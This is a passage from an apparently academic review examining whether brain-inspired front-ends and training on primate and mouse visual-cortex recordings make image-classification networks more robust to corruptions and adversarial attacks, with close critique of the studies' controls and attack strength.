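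Training data can increase both similarity to people and robustness, even among models with the same clean accuracy. Large web collections make the images in tests such as ImageNet-R more familiar to a network, and their variety may also bring its similarity judgements closer to people's. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet tended to increase both similarity to people and the ability to learn from few examples.

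Comparing only models trained on the same images rules out this explanation, and comparing only networks of one architecture rules out another. But each restriction leaves fewer models and a narrower range of similarity scores, which makes a real relation harder to detect. Experiments on matched networks avoid this trade-off.

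## Networks with built-in models of the retina and V1

Researchers can create matched networks by replacing a network's first layers with a fixed model of early vision and training the rest as usual. If the later layers, images and training procedure stay the same, any change in robustness comes from the new front-end. But these front-ends also filter the image, and many add noise. Either could make a network more robust, regardless of how closely the front-end resembles the brain.

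### How VOneNet works

The VOneNets of Dapello and colleagues are the best-known networks of this kind. An image passes through four stages, and the first three form the fixed front-end, called the VOneBlock.

1. *Filtering.* The block convolves the image with a bank of Gabor filters, each of which is a small grating that fades out away from its centre. If $u$ runs across the stripes and $v$ along them, a filter is
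$$g(u,v)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma_u^2}-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\Big)\cos(2\pi f u+\phi).$$
The model draws each filter's orientation, spatial frequency $f$ and size at random from distributions that physiologists measured in primate V1.

2. *Nonlinearities.* Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which pass on positive filter responses and set negative ones to zero. The other half imitate complex cells, which respond to a grating wherever its stripes fall. They combine the responses $r_1$ and $r_2$ of two filters a quarter of a cycle apart, in proportion to $\sqrt{r_1^2+r_2^2}$.

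3. *Noise.* A V1 cell's spike count varies between presentations of the same image, with a variance about equal to its mean. The block therefore replaces each activation $z$ with
$$z+\frac{\eta}{a}, \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\;az+b).$$
The constants $a=0.35$ and $b=0.07$ convert activations into the spike counts of a typical V1 population.

4. *Trainable layers.* A learned layer compresses the 512 channels to the number that the ordinary network expects at that point, and the rest of that network follows.

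The noise is so strong that its standard deviation exceeds the signal for activations below about 3. An activation of 1, for example, receives noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.42}/0.35 = 1.85$. Later layers must therefore pool many units to recognise anything.

The filters also require an assumption about how large the picture appears to the eye. For ImageNet, VOneNet sets this size at 8 degrees of visual angle, or 28 pixels per degree. The filter that models a cell responding most strongly to 4 cycles per degree therefore has stripes that repeat every 7 pixels.

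### Gains on corruptions and weak attacks

Dapello and colleagues reported that, on a benchmark combining white-box attacks with common corruptions, VOneNets outperformed the networks they were built from by 18% and the best competing methods by 3%. They also reported that all components of the VOneBlock worked together to improve robustness.

However, the attacks had only a sixteenth of the standard strength, according to Su and Kempe (2023) in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*. For the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, that is 1/1020, the same budget as in the correlation across 30 networks.

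The combined score also doesn't separate the gain on attacks from the gain on corruptions. Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022) tested the two separately in *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*. On ImageNet-C, VOneNet averaged 38.2% and its ordinary counterpart 38.1%, because large gains on some corruptions were offset by large losses on others.

| Corruption | Ordinary network | VOneNet | Difference |
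|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 45.6% | 58.4% | +12.8 |
| Glass blur | 25.5% | 32.9% | +7.4 |
| JPEG compression | 52.4% | 57.0% | +4.6 |
| Impulse noise | 26.6% | 30.5% | +3.9 |
| Snow | 30.5% | 25.3% | −5.3 |
| Contrast | 36.0% | 27.5% | −8.5 |
| Fog | 43.4% | 30.4% | −13.0 |

VOneNet did better on eight of the 15 corruptions, including all three kinds of noise, and worse on the other seven. It did well on fog and contrast only in comparison with adversarially trained networks, though Machiraju and colleagues praise brain-inspired models for their performance on these corruptions. The better adversarially trained network scored 7.0% on fog and 8.4% on contrast.

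They also attacked VOneNet with an adaptive form of PGD. At budgets of 0.25/255 and 1/255, the brain-inspired models in their study kept much more accuracy than ordinary networks, and some matched adversarially trained ones. At 4/255 and 8/255, the brain-inspired models fell well behind the adversarially trained ones. VOneNet's advantages therefore seem real but limited to very small attacks and to corruptions that mostly add or remove fine detail.

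### Attacks at standard strength

Su and Kempe tested the VOneBlock on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. They placed it in front of a small convolutional network and compared the combination with an adversarially trained network of the same kind. They also tried the wavelet scattering transform, a front-end that uses no monkey data. It applies fixed wavelets at several scales and orientations, takes the size of each response, averages it over a neighbourhood, and repeats the process. They tuned only the amount of Gaussian noise added afterwards.

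Because noise can stall a gradient attack, they averaged ten gradient samples at every step of PGD and used the version of AutoAttack that also averages gradients. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front-end with V1-like noise | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| V1 front-end without noise | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Random filters with V1-like noise | 68.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
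| Wavelets with Gaussian noise of 0.1 | 56.3 | 20.7 | 39.8 |
| Wavelets with Gaussian noise of 0.2 | 46.1 | 24.8 | 39.9 |
| Wavelets without noise | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

Under PGD, the V1 model's accuracy was 9.5%, less than a third of the adversarially trained model's. That is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, though an ordinary network would score zero under this attack. The best wavelet model did much better, but its clean accuracy was 30 percentage points lower than that of its noiseless version. The wavelet model with the weaker noise of 0.1 is the fairest comparison because its clean accuracy was about the same as the V1 model's. Its accuracy under PGD was more than twice as high.

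The AutoAttack scores look unreliable for models with noise. AutoAttack is an ensemble of attacks, so it should do at least as much damage as plain PGD, but the V1 model scored 18 points higher under it. The same reversal occurred in all 14 noisy models that Su and Kempe tested, while AutoAttack was the stronger attack in all four models without noise. Taken at face value, the AutoAttack column would support a different conclusion, because it puts the V1 model slightly ahead of adversarial training and the wavelet models far ahead of both.

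A likely cause is AutoAttack's test for success. Suppose a perturbation makes a noisy model err on 30% of passes. If the attack checks the perturbed image ten times, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.7^{10}$, or 97%. After one error, it counts the image as broken and may stop improving the perturbation, even though the model is still right on 70% of passes with new noise. Plain PGD keeps updating the perturbation for all 20 steps, regardless of the result of any single pass.

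A noisy model can therefore look more robust under the attack with the better reputation. Any successful attack sets an upper limit on robust accuracy, so each model should be judged by its lowest accuracy under any attack. This is 9.5% for the V1 model, 24.8% for the best wavelet model and 26.2% for the adversarially trained network. The first two figures could fall further, since ten samples give only a rough estimate of the average gradient.

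In their study of Brain-Score models, Hoak and colleagues took AutoAttack's failure to run on VOneNets as a sign that earlier work may have overestimated these networks' robustness. The small effect at 8/255 supports that suspicion for strong attacks, but AutoAttack's failure does not, because a test that cannot run gives no estimate of robustness.

Su and Kempe's comparison has limits too. The network behind each front-end had only a few layers, and the images were 32 pixels wide, whereas VOneNet was designed for images 224 pixels wide. Su and Kempe kept the VOneBlock's default settings, but *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) halved the filters' size and spatial frequency parameters to suit CIFAR-10. A better-fitted V1 model might have scored higher, though its accuracy under PGD would have had to triple to match adversarial training.

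### V1 fidelity, or filtering and noise

The table also includes results for networks with parts of the VOneBlock missing. Without noise, the Gabor filters gave almost no robustness. With noise but random filters instead of Gabor filters, accuracy under PGD was 0.1%. These results agree with the original claim that the components work together.

Su and Kempe then replaced the V1-like noise with simpler kinds and concluded that its biological form was indispensable to the V1 model. Their figures don't establish this, because every replacement was also weaker. The variance of the V1-like noise works out as

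$$\frac{az+b}{a^2} = 2.86\,z + 0.57,$$

so its standard deviation is at least 0.76, even for a silent unit. The plain Gaussian noise had standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.35. Another version had a variance of $z$, about a third as much or less. The V1 model may have lost its robustness simply because it had too little noise. A fair test would match the total amount.

The wavelet result suggests that a network can resist attacks without the measured properties of V1 cells. It is weaker evidence that the network needs nothing like V1, because wavelets of this kind closely resemble Gabor filters, and taking the size of their response is much like what a complex cell does. The scattering transform also averages over neighbourhoods and shrinks the 32 by 32 image to an 8 by 8 map, which removes fine detail that an attacker could use.

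The evidence that matching V1 improves robustness is better for common corruptions. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, built two versions of the VOneBlock that differed only in how they sampled their filters. One used the distributions measured in V1, while the other sampled every property evenly and independently over the same range. They removed the noise from both so that it couldn't explain any difference, and trained four copies of each model on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64×64-pixel images in 200 classes.

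| Model | Clean accuracy | Mean accuracy on 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 57.7% | 22.1% |
| V1 front-end, even sampling | 55.7% | 21.8% |
| V1 front-end, measured sampling | 56.6% | 23.9% |

The evenly sampled filters gave no overall benefit. Sampling filters from the measured distributions improved accuracy by about two percentage points over either alternative, and it was more accurate than even sampling on every corruption. Barbulescu and colleagues report the difference as a relative decrease of 8.7%, which sounds larger because the accuracies are low.

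They looked for the cause by estimating how much each group of filters affects the rest of the network. They multiplied the number of filters in a group by their average activation and by the average size of the next layer's weights on them. In the evenly sampled model, filters with high preferred frequencies and very small receptive fields had a disproportionate influence. V1 has very few such cells, so the other model included very few such filters.

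Some of these filters can barely be called gratings. At 32 pixels per degree, the highest frequency has a wavelength of 2.8 pixels, and the smallest receptive fields have a standard deviation of a tenth of a wavelength, or 0.3 pixels. Such a filter responds to little more than a single pixel and passes that pixel's noise into the network. The benefit of measured sampling might therefore come from leaving these filters out, which could be done without data from monkeys. Barbulescu and colleagues did not compare measured sampling with another distribution that avoids them.

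The researchers answer the objection that the V1-like model simply blurs the image. Both models had similar numbers of high-frequency filters, and the V1-like one was slightly more accurate on clean images. But they also found that its most influential filters responded most to somewhat lower frequencies, so a shift towards coarser structure could still explain part of the gain.

A V1-like first stage also does not make the rest of a network behave like the visual system. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (Harrington et al., 2023) measured the curvature of the path that a network's responses trace over the frames of a video. This path became steadily straighter from layer to layer in several brain-inspired models, but in a VOneNet it became more curved again after the V1 stage. Adversarial training, which has no obvious counterpart in the brain, produced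 straighter paths than the biological mechanisms did.

### Adding the retina and thalamus

Visual signals pass through the retina and then the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, before reaching V1. VOneNet leaves out both. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) adds another fixed block that models them with three operations.

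The first is light adaptation, which subtracts the local average brightness from each pixel and divides by it. Doubling the brightness of the whole image then changes nothing. The second is a centre-surround filter, which compares a small spot with its surroundings:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_c^2}\Big)-k\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_s^2}\Big).$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_s$ are the radii of the centre and the surround, and $k$ is their relative strength. The last operation, used only in the pathway that imitates the retina's parasol cells, divides each response by 0.3 plus the local contrast. For example, a response of 0.3 where the local contrast is also 0.3 becomes 0.5. If the response and the contrast both double, the result rises only to 0.67.

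Piper and colleagues tested the new block alone and in front of a noise-free V1 block. The table gives mean accuracy on the 15 corruptions of Tiny ImageNet-C, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Front-end | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% (58.0%) | 16.8% (45.1%) |
| V1 | 24.3% (57.4%) | 17.3% (43.1%) |
| Retina and thalamus | 24.7% (57.6%) | 19.1% (43.7%) |
| Both | 26.0% (55.7%) | 20.4% (43.6%) |

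Using both blocks together gave the best result with both networks, so they probably help in different ways. The V1 block alone added little to VGG16, so its benefit depends on the network that follows it. These results do not show that the model of the retina needs to be accurate, however. Engineers have long normalised brightness and contrast for reasons unrelated to biology, and the study did not test a non-biological version of these steps for comparison. It also did not test adversarial attacks.

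Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) filled that gap with a larger study, *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, which trained versions of ResNet-50 on full-size ImageNet with noise in both blocks. They tuned the earlier block automatically until its average responses matched six measured properties of cells in the thalamus, such as the size of the centre and surround. The combined network, EVNet, outperformed an ordinary ResNet-50 by 9.3% on average across corruptions, attacks and changes of style. When trained with PRIME, a method that randomly alters the training images, it beat PRIME alone by 6.2%, so the front-end improved robustness beyond what the altered images provided.

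That average includes $\ell_\infty$ attacks from 1/1020 up to 16/255, so it can improve even if the network has little resistance at 4/255. The researchers did run controls for gradient masking. Their similarity scores are harder to reconcile with the idea that V1 fidelity drives robustness. EVNet matched the tuning properties of V1 cells more closely than VOneNet did, but VOneNet predicted V1 responses better, so whether EVNet's front-end is more V1-like depends on the measure used.

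*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) models a different part of the retina, the electrical connections between neighbouring light receptors. It reports that a filter based on these connections makes several common architectures much more robust to various attacks. The filter processes the image before the network does, so the result is convincing only if the attacker's gradients also pass through the filter.

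### Training on foveated images

People see sharply only near the point they are looking at. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) proposes that constant exposure to blurred, washed-out peripheral vision teaches people to ignore the fine patterns that attacks exploit. Its method, R-Blur, imitates this loss of detail and colour before the image enters a network. R-Blur adds Gaussian noise, makes a colour copy and a grey copy, and blurs both more strongly with distance from a chosen fixation point. It then mixes the two copies so that the periphery has less colour. At test time, another network predicts five places where a person might look, and the model uses all five views.

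Shah and Raj compared R-Blur with VOneNet's front-end and with adversarial training on ImageNet. The attacks had $\ell_\infty$ budgets of about 0.5/255 to 2/255, or comparably small $\ell_2$ budgets.

| Method | Clean | Common corruptions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 70.3% | 33.6% | 0.1% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 39.0% | 17.2% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 34.2% | 43.5% |

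R-Blur lost about as much accuracy on clean images as adversarial training and was far less robust to attack, but it did best on corrupted images. Shah and Raj left Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur out of the corruption test because R-Blur applies both itself. The test still included other kinds of noise and blur, and training with R-Blur probably prepares a network for those too.

Removing one component at a time showed that noise during training mattered most, followed by the graded blur and the use of several fixation points. Reducing the colour made only a small difference. Uniform blur hardly improved robustness, and it reduced accuracy on clean images, so the graded pattern contributes something beyond ordinary blurring.

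They also tested R-Blur with a method that does not depend on how good any attack is. The method runs the network on 100,000 noisy copies of an image and calculates a radius from how consistent the answers are. With at least 99.9% confidence, no perturbation within that radius can change the majority answer. The guarantee applies only when the network votes over many noisy copies, which is slow, and not when it processes the image once.

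R-Blur networks trained without noise kept more than half the certified accuracy of R-Blur networks trained with noise, so the blur and loss of colour have some effect of their own. A network trained with Gaussian noise alone did slightly better than R-Blur when the certification noise matched its training noise. When the certification noise was twice as strong, R-Blur did better by more than 10 points on ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ radius of about 1.

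## Networks trained to match recordings from early visual cortex

A fixed front-end can copy only the properties of early vision that researchers know how to specify. Neural regularisation avoids this limit by using recorded brain activity to shape the network's weights during training. The studies in this section used recordings from V1 in mice or macaques, and most included controls to test whether real brain data was necessary.

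### The neural regularisation loss

The network trains on two goals at once. It has to classify labelled images, and it has to represent a second set of images in the way a brain does:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{similarity}}.$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second goal. $L_{\text{similarity}}$ turns representational similarity analysis into a training target. For each pair of images $i$ and $j$ that the animal saw, it compares their similarity in the brain, $S_{ij}^{\text{brain}}$, with their similarity in a layer of the network, $S_{ij}^{\text{net}}$. In the best-known version, the penalty for the pair is

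$$\big[\operatorname{arctanh}(S_{ij}^{\text{net}}) - \operatorname{arctanh}(S_{ij}^{\text{brain}})\big]^2.$$

The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, which increases the penalty for errors on very similar pairs. The penalty for a network similarity of 0.8 when the brain's is 0.9 is about 14 times the penalty for 0.1 when the brain's is 0.

Researchers can also train a readout from the network to predict the recorded responses, as in linear predictivity, instead of matching similarities. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* that matching similarities constrains the network more, because a readout can compensate for large differences between the network's representation and the brain's.

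### Training on mouse V1

Li and colleagues used mice because genetic tools allow simultaneous recordings from about 8,000 of their cells. The method has four steps.

1. *Record.* Awake mice viewed 5,100 grey ImageNet photographs for half a second each. They saw 100 of these ten times, which showed how reliably each cell responded.

2. *Remove noise.* A small three-layer network learned to predict each cell's response from the photograph, the mouse's pupil and its running speed. These predictions replaced the recorded responses. For the repeated photographs, similarities from single presentations correlated at 0.39 with the averages over repeats, while similarities from the predictions correlated at 0.73.

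3. *Compute the targets.* The researchers gave more weight to cells that responded reliably and that the small network predicted well. They computed similarities for all pairs of the other 5,000 photographs, about 12.5 million in total, and averaged them over eight recording sessions.

4. *Train jointly.* At each step, a ResNet-18 classified a batch of grey CIFAR-10 images and then matched the similarities of a batch of photograph pairs. It could match them in any mixture of five layers, and training usually settled on one early layer.

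Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the regularised network classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for an ordinary ResNet-18. It lost only a little accuracy on clean images.

Li and colleagues also trained networks to match either a shuffled version of the mouse similarities or targets from a layer of VGG-19 that predicts V1 responses well. Both sets of targets improved accuracy on noisy images, but less than the unshuffled mouse similarities did.

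They measured adversarial robustness by searching for the smallest perturbation that would change a network's answer on each of 1,000 test images. The table gives the median size of these perturbations, with the $\ell_\infty$ values also shown in steps of an 8-bit pixel value.

| Similarity targets | Median $\ell_\infty$ perturbation | In pixel steps | Median $\ell_2$ perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
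| None | 0.0025 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| VGG-19 layer | 0.0028 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse V1 | 0.0030 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Mouse V1 | 0.0034 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Training on the mouse targets improved robustness the most in both norms, but training on the shuffled targets produced about half of that gain (0.0005 of 0.0009 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 0.02 of 0.04 in the $\ell_2$ norm). About half of the improvement therefore did not depend on correct information about which photographs look alike to a mouse.

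The other half is harder to interpret, because the targets came from an artificial network fitted to a mouse's recorded responses. When Li and colleagues used the recorded responses directly, they did not see the same gain in robustness to noise. They attribute this to the variability of the recordings, which is plausible given the correlation of 0.39. But a small convolutional network also has its own tendencies, such as smoothing over fine detail, that could have contributed to the gain. Taking the targets from the same small network fitted to shuffled responses would be a useful control.

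### Macaque V1 and common corruptions

In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) studied monkeys instead of mice and tested a wider range of distortions. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques that viewed about 24,000 photographs for 120 milliseconds each. As in the mouse study, they first fitted a network to the recordings, then used it to predict V1 responses to all 100,000 training images in a greyscale version of Tiny ImageNet. They trained a VGG-19 to classify these images and to reproduce the predicted responses through a readout from one of its early layers.

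They tested it on 14 of the 15 common corruptions, none of which it had seen in training. To score a network's robustness, they divided its accuracy on each corruption by the accuracy of a VGG-19 trained only to classify, then averaged the 14 ratios. The VGG-19 itself therefore scores 100%.

| Additional training target | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Predicted V1 responses | 118% |
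| Recorded V1 responses | 109% |
| Predicted V1 responses, shuffled | 98% |

A score of 118% would mean an accuracy of only 23.6% if the ordinary network were 20% accurate on every corruption. The network trained on predicted responses did better than the ordinary network on nine of the 14 corruptions, mostly kinds of noise, blur and digital damage, but did not improve overall on the weather group. Its accuracy on clean images was 46.3%, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary network. Similarly, VOneNet did worse than an ordinary network on snow and fog.

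The shuffled control is more informative here than in the mouse study, because the whole benefit disappeared when the network was trained on an equally large but meaningless target. The gain therefore cannot come merely from giving the network a second task. Recorded responses gave half the gain of predicted ones, even though they covered fewer images, none of which came from the Tiny ImageNet training set. The benefit therefore did not depend entirely on replacing the recordings with a model's predictions.

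Safarani and colleagues also tested whether this kind of training can transfer robustness in principle. They trained the early layers of one network on corrupted images, then recorded its responses to clean images only. A new network that learned to reproduce those responses became nearly as robust as the original on most corruptions, although it had never seen a corrupted image. A system can therefore gain robustness by learning to reproduce another system's responses to clean images, as the fourth premise of the argument requires. However, the two networks had the same architecture, unlike a brain and a VGG-19.

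Across networks trained with 12 different proportions of neural data, those that predicted V1 better were also more robust. This correlation is consistent with similarity causing robustness but does not establish it, because a larger share of neural data increases every other effect of the additional training as well as the similarity to V1.

### What the controls rule out

Shuffling is one of several possible controls. A neural target has an average, a spread, and information about which images resemble each other. Researchers can replace the recordings with data that keep some of these features but not others.

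| Replacement for the brain data | What it keeps | What follows if it works equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers with arbitrary statistics | The presence of a second target | Almost any regularisation would help |
| Random numbers with the mean and spread of V1 responses | Simple response statistics | These statistics are enough |
| Shuffled V1 responses | Each neuron's full range of responses | The network does not need to know which image caused which response |
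| Similarities computed from pixels | Which images look alike | The useful information was already in the images |

Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues ran the first three of these controls in *Improved object recognition using neural networks* (2019). They trained CORnet-Z, a small network with four blocks that represent V1, V2, V4 and IT cortex, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. For the first ten of 100 passes through the training data, they also trained its V1 block to match similarities in the responses of 392 neurons to 270 natural images, recorded in anaesthetised macaques.

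Training networks to match V1 responses raised their accuracy on clean test images from 46.5% to 49.7%. Shuffled responses gave nearly the same gain, and random numbers with the same mean and spread as the V1 responses gave a somewhat smaller one. Random numbers with a much higher mean did worse than either. Federer and colleagues infer that the statistics of V1 responses matter, even if their exact content does not.

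The arithmetic of the controls suggests a simpler reading. The researchers used cosine similarity without subtracting the average response first. For two long lists of independent random numbers with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The values Federer and colleagues took from V1, $\mu = 0.495$ and $\sigma = 0.582$, give a target similarity of 0.42. The other control had a mean of 5 and the same spread, which gives 0.99. It therefore trained the network to represent all images almost identically, which would hamper any classifier. Its poor result does not show that V1's statistics are special, since a target of 0.2 or 0.6 might have worked as well as 0.42. Federer and colleagues did not search the range of possible means and spreads.

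Their study, which is sometimes cited as evidence of robustness, measured only robustness to wrong labels in the training set. It did not test corrupted images or adversarial attacks. Networks with neural targets were more robust when 10% to 50% of the labels were wrong. When 10% were wrong, random targets with matched statistics also helped.

Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, used the same network, the same image classes and recordings from the same experiment, but matched the network to the recordings more flexibly. Their method, deep canonical correlation analysis (Deep CCA), passes the activity of the network's V1 block through one small network and the brain responses through another. Each small network produces ten numbers per image, and training makes the two sets correlate as strongly as possible. The method can therefore ignore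 noisy neurons and find nonlinear relations that a similarity matrix would miss.

Accuracy on clean images rose from 47.4% to 52.3%, a larger gain than Federer and colleagues had found. Training with shuffled data came within 0.4 points of that result, so nearly all the gain was again unrelated to how V1 responds to particular images. ResNet-50, a stronger network, improved only from 68.1% to 68.6% at best, and higher weights on the neural term lowered its accuracy.

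In a test with the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, the network trained on real responses kept more accuracy at moderate attack strengths than the one trained on shuffled responses, and both outperformed the ordinary network. Pirlot and colleagues conclude that the detailed content of V1 responses contributes to robustness. At higher strengths the order changed, and training on random numbers from a standard normal distribution gave better results than training on the recordings.

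A network trained on real recordings can also be more robust than one trained on shuffled recordings because the shuffled recordings do harm. In *Monkey upload*, Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) trained CORnet-Z with Deep CCA on a different set of macaque V1 recordings and tested it on 19 corruptions of CIFAR-100, with ten repetitions of each model. After correction for multiple comparisons, V1 training gave no significant improvement on any corruption. When they added V4 and IT recordings, the Deep CCA networks still did not significantly outperform the ordinary network. Shuffling the recordings made the Deep CCA networks much less robust, so comparing only real with shuffled data would have suggested that the brain recordings helped.

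The effect of shuffling also depended on the loss. With one alternative to Deep CCA, Jain and colleagues found no difference between training on real and shuffled recordings. The result of a shuffled control may therefore not hold for other combinations of data and training method.

The controls suggest that correctly pairing images with responses matters more for robustness than for clean accuracy. In both CORnet-Z studies, most of the gain in clean accuracy remained after shuffling. With shuffling, the gain in robustness disappeared in the macaque study of corruptions and fell by about half in the mouse study of attacks. But shuffling removes both whatever is particular to how the brain represents the images and the information that some photographs look more alike than others.

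### Similarities computed from the images

In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) compared the V1 similarities from the mouse study with similarities computed directly from pixel values, after subtracting the mean and normalising. The two correlated at 0.83, so pixel similarity accounts for 69% of the variance in the V1 similarities, the targets meant to convey how a mouse sees.

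They then trained ResNet-18 on greyscale CIFAR-10 with the original loss, using pixel similarities instead of brain similarities. This recovered some of the robustness to Gaussian noise and to the Boundary Attack, a black-box method that uses only the network's decisions. It did not help against single-step perturbations computed on an ordinary network and transferred to the regularised one.

A cruder version of the pixel targets worked better. With a threshold $T$, usually 0.8, the target for two images with pixel similarity $S_{ij}$ becomes

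$$S_{ij}^{T} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_{ij} > T,\\ -1 & \text{if } S_{ij} < -T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Under the thresholded training target, two photographs with a pixel similarity of 0.85 must produce almost the same response in the network, while two with a similarity of 0.6 must produce unrelated responses. Networks trained this way performed about as well as those trained on mouse V1 in all three tests, and as few as 100 images were enough for a clear improvement. They also did better on common corruptions, especially those that add fine detail.

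Attias and colleagues suggest that the network becomes more robust because it learns, mostly in its earliest layer, to treat very similar images as small perturbations of one another. A network that responds in nearly the same way to two slightly different photographs may also respond in nearly the same way to a photograph and its noisy copy. This doesn't require brain recordings, although the mouse study led to the method.

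The result shows that neural data are unnecessary for these gains, but mouse V1 may still contribute something beyond pixel similarity, since two targets can produce equal robustness in different ways. The plain pixel targets were also clearly worse than the neural ones, so the extra range or the remaining 31% of the variance may matter. Attias and colleagues chose the threshold and the weight $\alpha$ partly by how much robustness they gave, which favours their method somewhat, and they replaced only the mouse targets. Safarani and colleagues' result with macaques is still the best evidence that V1 recordings contribute something of their own to corruption robustness, but it has no pixel-based control.

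### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Only three of these six studies ran adversarial attacks, and the attacks differed greatly in strength.

Li and colleagues ran the most demanding tests. They had full access to each network, tried many step sizes, ran PGD for up to 200 steps and, for the $\ell_2$ norm, used an attack that follows the boundary between two classes to find the smallest change that causes an error. These attacks are strong enough to support their claim that the median perturbation grew, but the growth was small. For at least half of the test images, an attacker could fool the regularised network by changing each pixel value by less than 1/255 of its range, whereas the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Li and colleagues give a median of 0.029, or 7.4/255, for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which is more than eight times the regularised network's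 median.

They also ran further attacks on newer versions of their networks and argue that gradient masking is unlikely, because attacks in the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts how many pixels change, worked equally well on all the networks. Masked gradients should have made those attacks fail too. However, the caption to the same results lists $\ell_0$ among the norms in which neural regularisation increased robustness, which leaves the argument in doubt.

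The evidence from Pirlot and colleagues is much weaker because it comes from a single-step attack, which relies on the loss continuing to rise in the direction of the initial gradient. If training makes the loss surface more curved, the step can miss damaging perturbations that a many-step attack such as PGD would find. The difference in robustness they found between networks trained on real and shuffled recordings could therefore reflect the shape of the loss surface and disappear under PGD.

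Attias and colleagues used only black-box attacks. The Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered image that the network misclassifies and gradually moves it back towards the original. They usually stopped it after 50 steps, but ran 10,000 for a separate analysis. After 50 steps, the remaining perturbation may be far larger than the smallest one that would fool the network. Comparing the networks trained on pixel and neural targets is still fair, because both faced the same attacks, but the results do not establish how robust either network is.

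SimBA, another black-box attack, alters one pixel or one frequency component at a time and keeps each change that lowers the network's confidence in the correct class. In one of their tests, neither the pixel targets nor the mouse V1 targets gave any protection against SimBA, which counts directly against a general claim of adversarial robustness.

Li and colleagues propose combining neural regularisation with adversarial training, but none of these studies tested the combination. Such a test would show whether brain data add to the robustness from adversarial training at perturbations of up to 8/255, where accuracy with neural regularisation alone is probably near zero.

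## Networks trained to match IT cortex or human brain signals

The recordings in the last section came from V1, the first cortical stage, which may be a poor source of robustness. A V1 cell responds to an edge in one small part of the image, so its activity changes when the object moves slightly. Cells in IT cortex usually keep responding to an object when its position or size changes. Jain and colleagues argue that V1 recordings also vary more because small shifts in the animal's gaze affect them strongly. If networks can acquire the brain's tolerance for image changes by training on brain data, recordings from later areas should work better than those from V1.

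### Training on macaque IT cortex

The strongest positive evidence comes from *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2022). The team recorded from electrodes in the IT cortex of six macaques, then used data from three to train the networks and kept data from the other three for testing. The training images showed objects from eight categories.

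They started with CORnet-S, a deeper relative of the CORnet-Z from the V1 studies, pretrained on ImageNet classification. They then continued training it with a neural regularisation loss whose similarity term rewards a higher CKA between the network's IT block and the recorded responses. The recordings directly constrained only the IT block, but the training could change every layer, including the early ones.

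Dapello and colleagues repeated this under many training conditions to produce a set of networks that resembled IT cortex to different degrees. They put the set through three tests:

1. how similar each network was to the IT cortex of the three held-out animals, on two image sets with different statistics;
2. how closely its errors on individual images matched those of people;
3. how accurate it remained under white-box adversarial attack.

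The networks that were more similar to IT cortex made more human-like errors and were more robust to attack. Dapello and colleagues call the correlation with human behaviour strong.

The use of held-out animals makes this evidence more persuasive than that from most of the V1 studies. A network could match the training animals by fitting quirks of electrode placement, but that would not make it more similar to a different monkey's brain. Dapello and colleagues also varied similarity through training, so their networks differed in fewer ways than a collection of published models does. Still, a condition that brings a network closer to IT cortex may also change other properties, such as the smoothness of its responses, and a correlation across conditions cannot separate these effects. The same problem applies to Safarani and colleagues' networks, which were trained on different amounts of V1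 data.

The relation between similarity and robustness also may not hold outside this set of networks. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, networks with adversarial training were no more similar to macaque V4 and IT cortex than ordinary ones. Networks can evidently become robust without becoming more IT-like, at least as measured by decision variable correlation.

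### Gains confined to familiar categories

Dapello and colleagues also found that the improvements in human-like behaviour and adversarial robustness carried over to images with different statistics, but not to object categories beyond the eight in the IT training set. This is a serious limit, because people's tolerance for small image changes does not seem to be restricted to particular kinds of object.

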